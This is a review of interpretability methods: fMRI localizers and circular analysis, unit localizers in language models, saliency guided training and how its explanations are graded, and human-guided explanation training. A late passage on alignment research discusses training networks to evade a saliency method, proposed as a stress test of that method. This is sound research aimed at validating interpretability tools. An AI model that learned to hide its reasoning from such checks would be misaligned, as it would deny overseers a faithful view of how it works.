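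A localizer also reduces the number of tests. Searching 50,000 voxels requires p < 0.000001 under the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Testing a single region requires only p < 0.05. Many researchers avoided the stricter threshold by not correcting. Of 1,705 articles in one database that gave a p-value for a brain location, 49 per cent gave only uncorrected values.

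In their third argument, which anticipated the 2009 debate, Saxe and colleagues described a practice they called "voxel-sniffing". A researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, looks nearby for the voxel that shows this most clearly, and presents that voxel's response as the result. With a localizer, noise in the selection scan can't bias the main experiment's result towards the hypothesis.

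### The case against

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006), in *A critique of functional localisers*, argued that a localizer is usually part of a larger experiment that the researcher has split up. Suppose the question is whether attention changes the response to faces. A full factorial design would include every combination of picture and attention:

| | Attended | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | measured | measured |
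| Objects | measured | measured |

The researcher could find the region by comparing the rows and then test attention by comparing the columns. If the researcher uses a localizer instead, the objects might appear only in that separate scan, leaving just the top row in the main experiment. The main experiment could then show that attention raises the response to faces, but not whether it raises the response to objects just as much. Friston and colleagues concluded that localizers can be unnecessary, and that some lead to a biased and overly restricted picture of the brain.

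Saxe and colleagues replied that the extra cells leave less scanning time for the conditions the researcher cares about. In 40 minutes of scanning, the full factorial design allows 10 minutes for each of its four cells, while a 5-minute localizer leaves 17.5 minutes for each of the two conditions of interest. They also objected that a factorial design gives a biased estimate of the effect used to find the region, because it estimates that effect from the same data.

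Friston and Henson (2006) answered in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that nobody would test that effect in its own region. Researchers would test the other effects, which are independent of it, just as the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference. Under the condition that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later gave, this independence holds only when the design is balanced. Saxe and colleagues are also right that measuring how strongly a region prefers faces requires data that were not used to select it.

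Friston and Henson called the claimed advantage in statistical power "nonsense". The correction for multiple comparisons depends on how much of the brain a researcher searches, and an ordinary whole-brain analysis can also restrict its search to a small volume. They added that merging the localizer with the main experiment gives a more precise estimate of the noise. This is correct, but merging adds no measurements of the critical conditions.

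Their more serious objection was that a localizer limits what a study can find. A researcher who measures only the face area can't tell whether an effect there is also present across much of the brain. Comparing faces with objects activates areas in the occipital and superior temporal cortex too, yet people outside the field tend to think the face area is where the brain processes faces. Different subjects might also use different regions for the same task, and a method that labels regions by function would treat them as the same. The localizer's task may also differ from that of the main experiment, and a region's preference for faces can change with the task.

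Saxe and colleagues recommended measuring several regions or combining a localizer with a whole-brain search. In one of their examples, three neighbouring regions responded to photographs of body parts, but only one, in the right hemisphere, responded more to body parts shown from another person's viewpoint. A laboratory in Wales and another in the United States found this effect using different pictures and scanners. The effect was too small to appear in a whole-brain analysis of twelve subjects.

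### Patches inside the face area

A localizer scan prevents circularity only in the selection made with its data. If a researcher then chooses voxels within the region, that choice also needs independent data.

Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006), in *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, scanned the region with unusually small voxels. They reported that patches highly selective for faces lay among patches highly selective for other object categories. The region's moderate response to objects in ordinary scans might therefore be an average over these specialized patches.

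Noise alone could produce such patches, so Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher (2007) checked the finding by using separate data to select the patches and to measure their responses. The preference for faces persisted, but the strong preferences for other objects did not. This removed the evidence for highly selective patches but did not show that the area is uniform. Later high-resolution scans showed reliable responses to cars in a small part of the area, which were stronger in people who knew more about cars.

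### The contrast still defines the region

Independent scans do not correct a badly chosen contrast. Suppose the faces in a localizer hold the subjects' attention better than the objects do. Some of the voxels it selects will then respond to attention rather than to faces. If the main experiment compares the same kinds of picture, those voxels will again respond more to the faces, and the result will seem to confirm that the region specializes in faces. The two scans have independent noise, but they share the difference in attention. A factorial design has the same weakness, because it also uses a contrast to choose the voxels.

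Researchers can detect the problem by including conditions that separate the possible explanations. Saxe and colleagues describe how Epstein and Kanwisher did this in 1998, after finding a region that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. A furnished room contains many objects as well as a spatial layout, so this contrast could not show which mattered, even if repeated on new subjects. In a second experiment, Epstein and Kanwisher showed subjects furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture rearranged at random without the room. The region responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, so layout alone appeared to be enough.

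### Localizers for language models

Two language models have no common anatomy, so comparing "the same" part of each is a problem much like the one that led neuroscientists to localizers. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the activity of every unit (a single number in a layer's output). They used a t-test to rank the units by how much more active each was for sentences than for non-words, and called the top 1 per cent the model's "language network". In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units in each, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

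They then set the chosen units to zero and tested the model on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. For comparison, they also zeroed an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, repeating the draw three times. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks, as a percentage. The first row is the mean for all ten models.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units removed | Top 1% of language units removed | Random 1% removed |
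|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Mistral-7B normally finished the familiar sentence when asked to continue "The quick brown fox". It still did so after random units were removed, but after the language units were removed, it wrote little except "fool" repeatedly.

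This design is not circular in the sense of the 2009 debate. The test items differ from the localizer's sentences, and the test measures accuracy after ablation, whereas the units were selected by their activation. AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the selected units' responses to new sentences and non-words. The units still responded most to sentences, and less to arithmetic and computer code.

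But the results don't establish that the units specialize in language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding their values can ruin performance. A method that selects for large activation differences may pick these outliers, and setting them to zero would damage the model whatever their function. Randomly chosen units would include fewer outliers, so they would make a poor comparison.

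The t-test weakens the part of this objection about selection, because it divides the difference in activation by its standard error. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 therefore leaves its rank unchanged. Outlier units could still rank highly for other reasons, and zero is an abnormal value for them. A better control would be random units with similarly large activations.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. A person with damaged language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a language model without its language units can't understand any question asked in words. The ablation therefore can't distinguish units for language from units the model needs for everything.

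### Localizers that found less

The same study tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One contrasted 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones to find units for demanding reasoning. The other contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The results varied between models. Removing the reasoning units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on a mathematics test from 40 to 32 per cent, while removing random units did not lower it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, both kinds of removal lowered the score by about two points. Falcon-7B's score was already at the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so removing units could hardly lower it.

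In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, using six benchmarks and adding a control group of the least active units. Removing the localized units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones on any benchmark. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer hurt performance more than removing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

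One reason may be that taking the top 1 per cent always returns a network. Even if no unit distinguished false beliefs from outdated photographs, the researcher would still get about 1,300 units, ranked highest because of noise. With only twenty stories and more than 100,000 units, some units are likely to show a large difference by chance. A brain localizer with a fixed threshold, by contrast, can find no region. The independent test helped here because a score based on the original twenty stories would have made the selected units look specialized.

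The choice of localizer also affects the conclusion. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested six predictions about theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning, using several localizer datasets on 13 models. Five of the six estimates were clearly above zero with one dataset, but only two were with each of two others. The units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found could be responding to vocabulary, meaning or grammar, because sentences and non-words differ in all three. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a narrower contrast, between grammatical sentences and matching ungrammatical ones.

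### Choosing units by their effect

Some researchers choose units by estimated effect on the answer instead of by activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they used a gradient to estimate how much the model's answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other problem in the pair. They selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, actually replaced those neurons' values and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

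Replacing one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. For language neurons, the figures were 20.4 and less than 0.5 per cent. Comparing domains is a more informative control than replacing random units, because replacing neurons that the model needs for everything would have lowered accuracy in all four domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results.

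Tasks within a domain also share wording, which could make them appear to share neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests the finer division depends on being able to solve the problems, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and may represent their wording less precisely. Separate checks of how similar the prompts were in meaning supported the same conclusion.

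Hanna and colleagues had found much less structure when they compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models. On a scale where 1 means identical, two circuits for grammar, word forms or word meaning typically overlapped by 0.15, while one of these and a circuit for reasoning or factual knowledge overlapped by 0.11. However, circuits for the language tasks performed one another's tasks better than they performed the other tasks. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, and one compared neurons while the other compared connections between components. Han and colleagues also included close variants of the same task, such as arithmetic in different formats, which probably raised their averages within domains.

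Researchers who estimate effects still need to define what they are locating. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models, ranking them by gradient times activation and measuring the damage on held-out sentences when they were removed. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while removing the English units reliably hurt English more in only five. Under a different measure of importance, most models still showed some language-specific structure, but which language appeared localized, and how cleanly, changed.

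## Training a network to have cleaner saliency maps

Saliency guided training uses a saliency map to change the network at every update, whereas a localizer leaves the network unchanged. Researchers then judge the trained network by its saliency maps. Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi (2021) developed the procedure in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* to deal with noisy gradients. In an ordinary image classifier, many background pixels that barely affect the prediction still have small gradients, which speckle the map. SmoothGrad averages away some of this noise after training. Ismail and colleagues wanted to train a network whose plain gradient maps were already clean, without losing accuracy.

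### The algorithm

Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every input feature (a pixel, a word or one reading in a time series), and rank the features by it.
2. Copy the input X and replace the k lowest-ranked features with uninformative values, such as random ones. Call the masked copy X̃.
3. Run the network on both versions and adjust its weights to reduce

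L(f(X), y) + λ × KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃))

L is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the network gives class c the probability p_c on the full input and q_c on the masked copy, KL is the sum over all classes of p_c × log(p_c / q_c). It is zero only when the two sets are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the KL term.

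Suppose a network is 95 per cent confident that a film review is negative, and masking the review's lowest-ranked words lowers that confidence to 80 per cent. The KL term is then about 0.094. If further training raises its confidence on the masked review to 94 per cent, the term falls to about 0.001, because the network has learned to classify the review almost as confidently without those words.

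The ranking and the training affect each other. Once the network can classify inputs without a feature, the feature's gradient tends to shrink, so it ranks low again and the next update masks it again. The classification loss counteracts this if the feature carries information that no other feature does. But if two features carry the same information, the loss doesn't favor either one, and the network may permanently stop using whichever happened to rank lower early in training.

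### Five related graders

Ismail and colleagues made saliency maps of the trained networks with five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP. Training also used the plain gradient to choose which features to mask. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. It uses each unit's change in output divided by its change in input, where the chain rule would use the unit's slope at one point. Gradient SHAP averages the gradients at random points between a reference input and the real one.

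A very small network shows how closely the five are related. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients for a single-layer network, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth curve. The other three can be derived in the same way. Below, u is the reference input.

| Method | Score for feature i |
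|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of H at the input × wᵢ |
| SmoothGrad | average slope over noisy copies × wᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope between u and x × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) |
| DeepLIFT | the same as Integrated Gradients |
| Gradient SHAP | approximately the same as Integrated Gradients |

The slope is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by the size of wᵢ, while the other three rank them by the size of wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ). The five methods therefore produce only two rankings in this network, and both depend on the same weights. The methods differ more in deep networks, but their agreement is still much weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated methods would be.

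### Comparing the loss with the scores

For text, Ismail and colleagues scored the explanations by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. To calculate sufficiency, a researcher removes the low-ranked words and compares the new output with the original one, which is almost exactly what the KL term does during training. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

|sufficiency| ≤ √(KL / 2)

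In the film review example, a KL of 0.094 means that masking can change the confidence by at most about 0.22 (the actual change was 0.15). At a KL of 0.001, the limit is about 0.02. Training that drives the KL term towards zero therefore forces sufficiency towards zero, its ideal value.

The bound strictly applies only when training and grading remove the same words in the same way. The grader may keep far fewer words than the training did, rank them by a different gradient method, or delete words that the training would have replaced. Grading also uses new texts. These differences make the score less dependent on the training, but not independent of it.

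Comprehensiveness is less closely related, because calculating it means removing the highlighted words, which the training never does. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either is enough for a confident prediction. Highlighting only "terrible" gives a perfect sufficiency score, since that word alone preserves the prediction, but a comprehensiveness of zero, since the prediction stays the same when "terrible" is removed. This highlighting still satisfies the KL term. Training can raise comprehensiveness indirectly, though, because a network that ignores low-ranked words has to base its prediction on the high-ranked ones.

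An experiment in *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) shows how closely each score follows its own loss. The system trains a text classifier together with a component that highlights words, and the training loss can include either score. KL divergence is one option for the sufficiency loss, and in their tests it worked about as well as the form they preferred. The table gives their results on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews.

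| Scores in the training loss | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.255 | 0.142 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.152 | 0.166 |
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Both | 0.113 | 0.302 |

The top row is only roughly comparable to the others, because that system used two separate language models while the others shared one. But training on sufficiency alone did little for comprehensiveness, and training on comprehensiveness alone gave the worst sufficiency of the four.

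The same experiments suggest that a network trained this way doesn't just learn to ignore missing words and score well on sufficiency whichever words are highlighted. Chan and colleagues trained one classifier on both scores with randomly chosen words as the highlights. Its sufficiency was a poor 0.327 (lower is better), even though the loss included sufficiency throughout training. With words chosen by Integrated Gradients, the score was 0.171. A few random words often don't contain the answer, and training can't change that. In saliency guided training, however, the network influences which words rank highly and can adapt to rely on them.

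### Scores on text

Ismail and colleagues used datasets from ERASER, the benchmark in which people marked the evidence in each text. The clearest gains were on its film reviews:

| Movies dataset | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Gradient | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Comprehensiveness, Gradient | 0.200 | 0.240 |
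| Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | 0.265 | 0.306 |

In relative terms, the sufficiency scores improved by 69 and 96 per cent, and the comprehensiveness scores by 20 and 15 per cent. In absolute terms, comprehensiveness improved by about as much or more, because sufficiency started close to zero and had little room to fall. These four pairs of numbers can't show which score the training favoured.

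The results were weak on two other datasets, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On both, randomly chosen words had a better sufficiency score than the words the saliency methods highlighted. This counts against the method, because sufficiency is the score its training should improve most. Ismail and colleagues give only one random score per dataset. A random score for each network would be more informative, because readers could then subtract the training's effect on random words from its effect on highlighted ones.

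They also tuned k separately for each dataset and kept the masking rule that "gave the best results". Both choices could have favoured settings that happened to score well. Pre-registering k and the masking rule would have prevented this, but the KL term would still have overlapped with sufficiency.

Chan and colleagues later used the method to train another language model, BigBird, on five datasets. They used Integrated Gradients both to choose which words to mask during training and to produce the explanations they graded. In each pair of figures below, the first is for ordinary training and the second is for saliency guided training.

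| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.258 → 0.113 | 0.119 → 0.147 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.219 → 0.071 | 0.134 → 0.124 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.378 → 0.324 | 0.216 → 0.197 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.222 → 0.033 | 0.162 → 0.214 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.414 → 0.361 | 0.308 → 0.288 |
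| Average | 0.298 → 0.180 | 0.188 → 0.194 |

Sufficiency improved on every dataset, by 40 per cent on average. Comprehensiveness improved on two datasets, worsened on three, and rose by 3 per cent on average. Someone who saw only the sufficiency scores would conclude that the training had made the explanations much more faithful. Each score is an average over three training runs, and some varied a lot between runs (the MultiRC comprehensiveness of 0.214 has a standard deviation of 0.105), so the changes in comprehensiveness on individual datasets mean little. The gain in sufficiency is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared on every dataset.

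Comparing the saliency maps with the words that people had marked is a useful third test, because training didn't use those words. On one standard measure of agreement, scored from 0 to 100, the average across five datasets was 33.1 with ordinary training and 33.2 with saliency guided training. On another, the average rose from 43.0 to 44.2. These results give no sign that the maps became more faithful, but they don't rule it out, because a network need not use the words that people would.

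### Signals planted in time series

The most independent test in the 2021 paper uses synthetic time series. Each example is a grid of readings, with several variables measured at many moments. Nearly all of the grid is noise, and the researchers plant the signal that determines the class in known cells, so they can check whether a saliency map highlights those cells. The maps still come from gradient methods, but training never uses the planted locations, so they provide an independent standard for grading the maps, much as an independent localizer would.

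Precision measures how much of the highlighted saliency falls on planted cells, and Ismail and colleagues report how much better it is than random. After the new training, a convolutional network's precision under Integrated Gradients rose from 0.233 to 0.291. A Transformer's precision fell from 0.061 to 0.044 under Integrated Gradients and from 0.069 to 0.023 under Gradient SHAP. The Transformer's maps were only slightly better than random before the new training and even closer to random afterwards.

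The gain for the convolutional network is probably the paper's best evidence that saliency guided training can be useful, since overlap with the loss can't explain it in any simple way. The Transformer results are evidence against a general benefit. Transformers were already the standard design for language models by 2021 and have since spread to images and many other kinds of data.

The planted cells contain the signal, but they may not be the cells the network uses. Suppose the researchers plant the signal in 100 cells and any ten are enough to identify the class. A network may learn to use just ten. A perfectly faithful map would then highlight only those ten, and recall would penalize it for missing the other 90. Precision doesn't penalize those omissions, but if the network has learned to respond to some of the noise, a faithful map will highlight that noise and score lower on precision.

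So higher precision could mean that the network stopped responding to noise, or that its behaviour stayed much the same and its gradients became a better description of it. Both would be improvements, and a researcher could tell them apart by replacing the noise cells with fresh noise and measuring how much the output changes. If the output changes less after saliency guided training than before, the network has become less sensitive to noise.

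### The regularization defence

Ismail and colleagues describe their procedure as a form of regularization, a constraint on training that favours simpler or smoother networks. They argue that its benefit doesn't depend on the gradient used for masking, because the benefit appears under several saliency methods. This would be strong support if the methods made unrelated errors.

Bhusal and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect gradient methods to improve together. In their single-layer network, the change in the gradient between an input x and a nearby input x′ is at most

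C × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where C is the greatest curvature of H and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. A similar limit holds for Integrated Gradients, with an extra term for the slope of H. Any training that flattens the curve or shrinks the weights therefore tends to steady both kinds of map. One change in the network can raise several scores at once, as the defence claims, but for the same reason the several scores amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues fits this explanation, since training on plain gradients improved the maps from other gradient methods more reliably than those from methods that perturb the input.

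Saliency maps can also become cleaner when the loss doesn't include them. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image in whatever way most increases the loss and then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. They measured how concentrated the saliency was with the Gini index, which is 0 when saliency is spread evenly over all the pixels and near 1 when a few pixels have almost all of it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68 and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent.

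The sparser maps also changed more for a given change in the network's output, with an instability score of 2.55 against 2.33 for ordinary training. A map can therefore be a less dependable guide to the network even when it looks much cleaner. Bhusal and colleagues added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps, but this reduced the instability only to 2.54 on these photographs, though it helped more on pictures of clothing. Ordinary networks had the most stable maps by this measure on all three datasets and with both saliency methods.

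If saliency guided training is useful regularization, it should also improve results that don't depend on saliency maps. There is little sign of this in its accuracy. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of saliency guided and ordinary training for six combinations of dataset and network. In five, the two were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and neither was consistently better. In the sixth, a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.8 per cent with saliency guided training and 94.6 per cent with ordinary training. These results mostly support the original paper's claim that the method preserves accuracy, but a regularizer usually has to do more than that to be worth using.

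Saliency guided training can also leave a network's shortcuts in place. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Ordinary networks sometimes relied on shortcuts, such as tags printed near the edge of the image, which can correlate with a diagnosis in one hospital's data but not in another's. After saliency guided training, the heatmaps looked slightly better in the published examples, but the shortcuts remained. This is expected, because the algorithm masks features with low gradients, and a shortcut that drives the prediction has a high gradient. If the network does rely on the tag, a heatmap that highlights the tag is accurate, and the flaw is in the network.

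### Later versions and how researchers graded them

Most direct successors have kept the original circularity. *SaliencyDecor* retains the KL term and adds one that makes the network's internal features less correlated, on the theory that correlated features scatter the gradient over many redundant directions. Its main evidence is again gradient maps, along with a test that removes pixels from handwritten digits according to their saliency and tracks how fast accuracy falls. The area under the accuracy curve, where smaller is better, was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for saliency guided training and 3,707 for *SaliencyDecor*.

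This test is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency, so the KL term doesn't directly optimize for it, and the improvement is some evidence of better maps. But accuracy also falls faster in a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels, whichever ones are removed. Karkehabadi and colleagues could have checked for this by also removing pixels in random order. If the new network lost accuracy faster in that test too, part of its better score would come from this sensitivity rather than from better maps.

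Tests of this kind also depend on details that have little to do with the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. The replacement is a particular concern after saliency guided training, because the network has already been trained on inputs with pieces replaced. If the test uses the same replacement values as the training, it gives that network an advantage over an ordinary one.

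*DeepFaith* (2025) introduces circularity by training the explanation method rather than the network. It collects saliency maps of the same input from many existing methods, removes near-duplicates, filters the rest with ten faithfulness metrics, and trains a new explainer on the remaining maps. The network stays the same, so only the explainer can become fitted to the metrics. A high score for the explainer on any of those ten metrics would be partly a result of the filtering.

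Several groups have used evaluation measures less closely tied to the training. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) tests image classifiers by their accuracy on datasets that they weren't trained on. The training steers the network with a guide map for each image. Replacing the automatic maps with ones labelled by people raised accuracy on one such dataset, SUN09, from 39.0 to 45.4 per cent. The automatic maps must therefore have lacked something useful, which a saliency score based on those same maps would probably not have revealed. However, accuracy on new data doesn't measure whether the network has become easier to understand.

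*Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and bases part of the reward on how well the model's saliency maps match the relevant part of the image. The researchers then added random noise to either the foreground or the background of test images and measured accuracy, which requires no saliency map. Compared with the original model, the trained one lost more accuracy when the noise was in the foreground and less when it was in the background. This is good evidence that training changed what the model relies on, which is closer to what a saliency score is supposed to measure. An error in the saliency method alone could not produce this result. However, the test images came from the project's own dataset, so a systematic mistake in how it marks the foreground could affect both the reward and the test.

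People can also grade the maps. In Bhusal and colleagues' study of 65 people, participants rated the maps from adversarial training with blurring as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, and people may simply prefer tidy pictures.

Chan and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which five annotators saw 50 film-review sentences with highlighted words and guessed what the classifier had predicted. When the highlights came from a classifier trained with a version of saliency guided training that also learned from human-marked words, the annotators guessed correctly 80.8 per cent of the time. With no highlighting, they scored 92.0 per cent and were more confident. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because without highlighting the annotators had to match the true label, not the classifier's prediction. Highlighting the words that people had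 marked as evidence did no better, at 81.2 per cent, so the highlighting itself may have been distracting. The study didn't test highlights from an ordinarily trained classifier, so it doesn't show whether saliency guided training helped or hurt.

That gap matters most for the 2021 method. The most needed test would apply the same explanation method to an ordinary network and a saliency guided one, then judge the explanations by human evaluation or interventions. The evaluations by Chan, Li, Karkehabadi and their colleagues don't include it. A failed replication of a related idea is a reason not to assume how that test would turn out. LICO, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses language descriptions to improve both an image classifier and its explanations. *Reproducibility study of “LICO”* tested it with Grad-CAM and with RISE, which masks random parts of an image and records the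 effect on the output, and mostly could not reproduce the original results.

### Whether to train towards the grader at all

In *QAPR 3 interpretability guided training of neural nets*, a roundup of research for people working on AI alignment, Quintin favours training a network to suit a saliency method. Before reading the literature, Quintin thought a saliency method should be correct whatever the network's weights were. But it is probably possible to train a network to be harder to interpret, and there is no reason to think that ordinary training makes networks as interpretable as they can be. Disturbing the low-saliency parts of an input should matter less than disturbing the high-saliency parts, and training can enforce this. Quintin accepts that such training won't guarantee that the saliency method is always right, but thinks it can rule out many cases in which the method is definitely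 wrong.

This is a fair defence of the training, and the KL term does enforce a property that good maps should have, but it is a much weaker defence of the grading. Sufficiency matters only as evidence that the explanation describes how the network works, and training a network for sufficiency can make that evidence unreliable. Training a classifier to give correct labels and then grading it on their accuracy is not usually considered circular, provided the test examples are new, because correct labels are what researchers want.

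One way to keep the benefit without the circularity is to mask inputs at random. Madsen and colleagues, including Ismail, did this when they trained Steerling-8B, hiding each token with some probability so that no saliency method influenced the choice. Random masking would also be a good control for the 2021 method. A researcher could keep the KL term but mask k features at random. If the scores rose as much as with gradient ranking, the gain would come from training on masked inputs.

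Quintin also proposes a way to test the saliency method itself. The test uses a dataset in which annotators have marked every feature that could reveal the correct answer, so no network can do well without using them. Researchers penalize the network for any saliency on those features, and increase the penalty until the maps show almost none. The network can then keep its accuracy only by using the marked features in ways that the saliency method doesn't detect. If accuracy collapses, the method is hard to evade, but if it stays high, the maps are wrong and a good score from that method after training would mean very little. The annotations must be complete, because even one useful feature left unmarked would let the network keep its accuracy without evading the saliency method.

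## Training image question-answering models to look where people look

Saliency guided training uses the network's own gradients to select which features to mask. Researchers can instead ask people which parts of an input matter and train the network's explanations to match their answers. Because these human judgements are separate from the network, researchers can replace them with meaningless ones to test whether they made any difference.

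### Penalizing a wrong explanation

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set out the basic method. A person marks the features that should not affect the answer, and training keeps the gradient small on those features. The loss is

−Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙ_d × gₙ_d)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k on example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise, and gₙ_d is the gradient of the sum of all classes' log probabilities with respect to that feature. The third term keeps the network's weights θᵢ small.

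Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training but 55 per cent on the test. When the annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96 per cent that the same network reaches on digits without squares. This test doesn't depend on any explanation method, because it measures only accuracy.

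However, Ross and colleagues noted that marking every feature as irrelevant can improve generalization, since it makes the network smoother. A penalty on explanations can therefore help even if the annotations contain no information. The annotations clearly did matter in one of their experiments, which used small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one of which used only the corner pixels. Penalizing the network for using any pixels except the corners let it reach 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalizing it for using the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples.

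### HINT and SCR

A visual question-answering model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?" Many such models answer "yellow" because that is the usual answer, without using the image much. A model has poor visual grounding if its answers don't depend on the relevant part of the image. A dataset called VQA-CP tests for this by giving each type of question different common answers in the training and test sets. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "What sport...?" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set.

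Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to improve grounding with records of where people look. In an earlier study, people had seen blurred images and sharpened parts of them until they could answer a question. HINT uses these records, which cover about 6 per cent of the data, in three steps:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the image. Each region gets a human score, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the region.
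2. The model's importance score for a region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features.
3. For every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, the loss adds the difference between the model's two importance scores. It also includes the ordinary loss for wrong answers.

For example, suppose people attend more to a skateboard than to the boy riding it, but the model's importance scores are 0.2 for the skateboard and 0.5 for the boy. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

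HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5 to 46.7 per cent, and on the standard VQA v2 dataset from 62.9 to 63.4 per cent. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human scores rose from −0.09 to 0.18. This correlation was calculated with the same gradient formula and the same kind of human attention maps as were used in training. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that it measures what the loss was meant to improve, but pointed out that the improvement carried over to new images. That rules out memorization of the training images, but not an artefact shared by the training and the evaluation.

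Selvaraju and colleagues' other evidence has similar limits. In a study of image captioning, raters found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9 per cent of comparisons and the original in 33.1 per cent, but they were judging maps made with the same gradient method used in training. The researchers also trained a model to match the human scores with its attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to its summary of the image, instead of its gradients. Accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve (39.4 per cent). They argued that this was because attention is a poor guide to what the model uses, since its correlation with the effect of hiding each region was only 0.10, against 0.48 for gradients. But the result is also consistent with HINT's gain coming from some side effect of penalizing gradients and having little to do with the human data.

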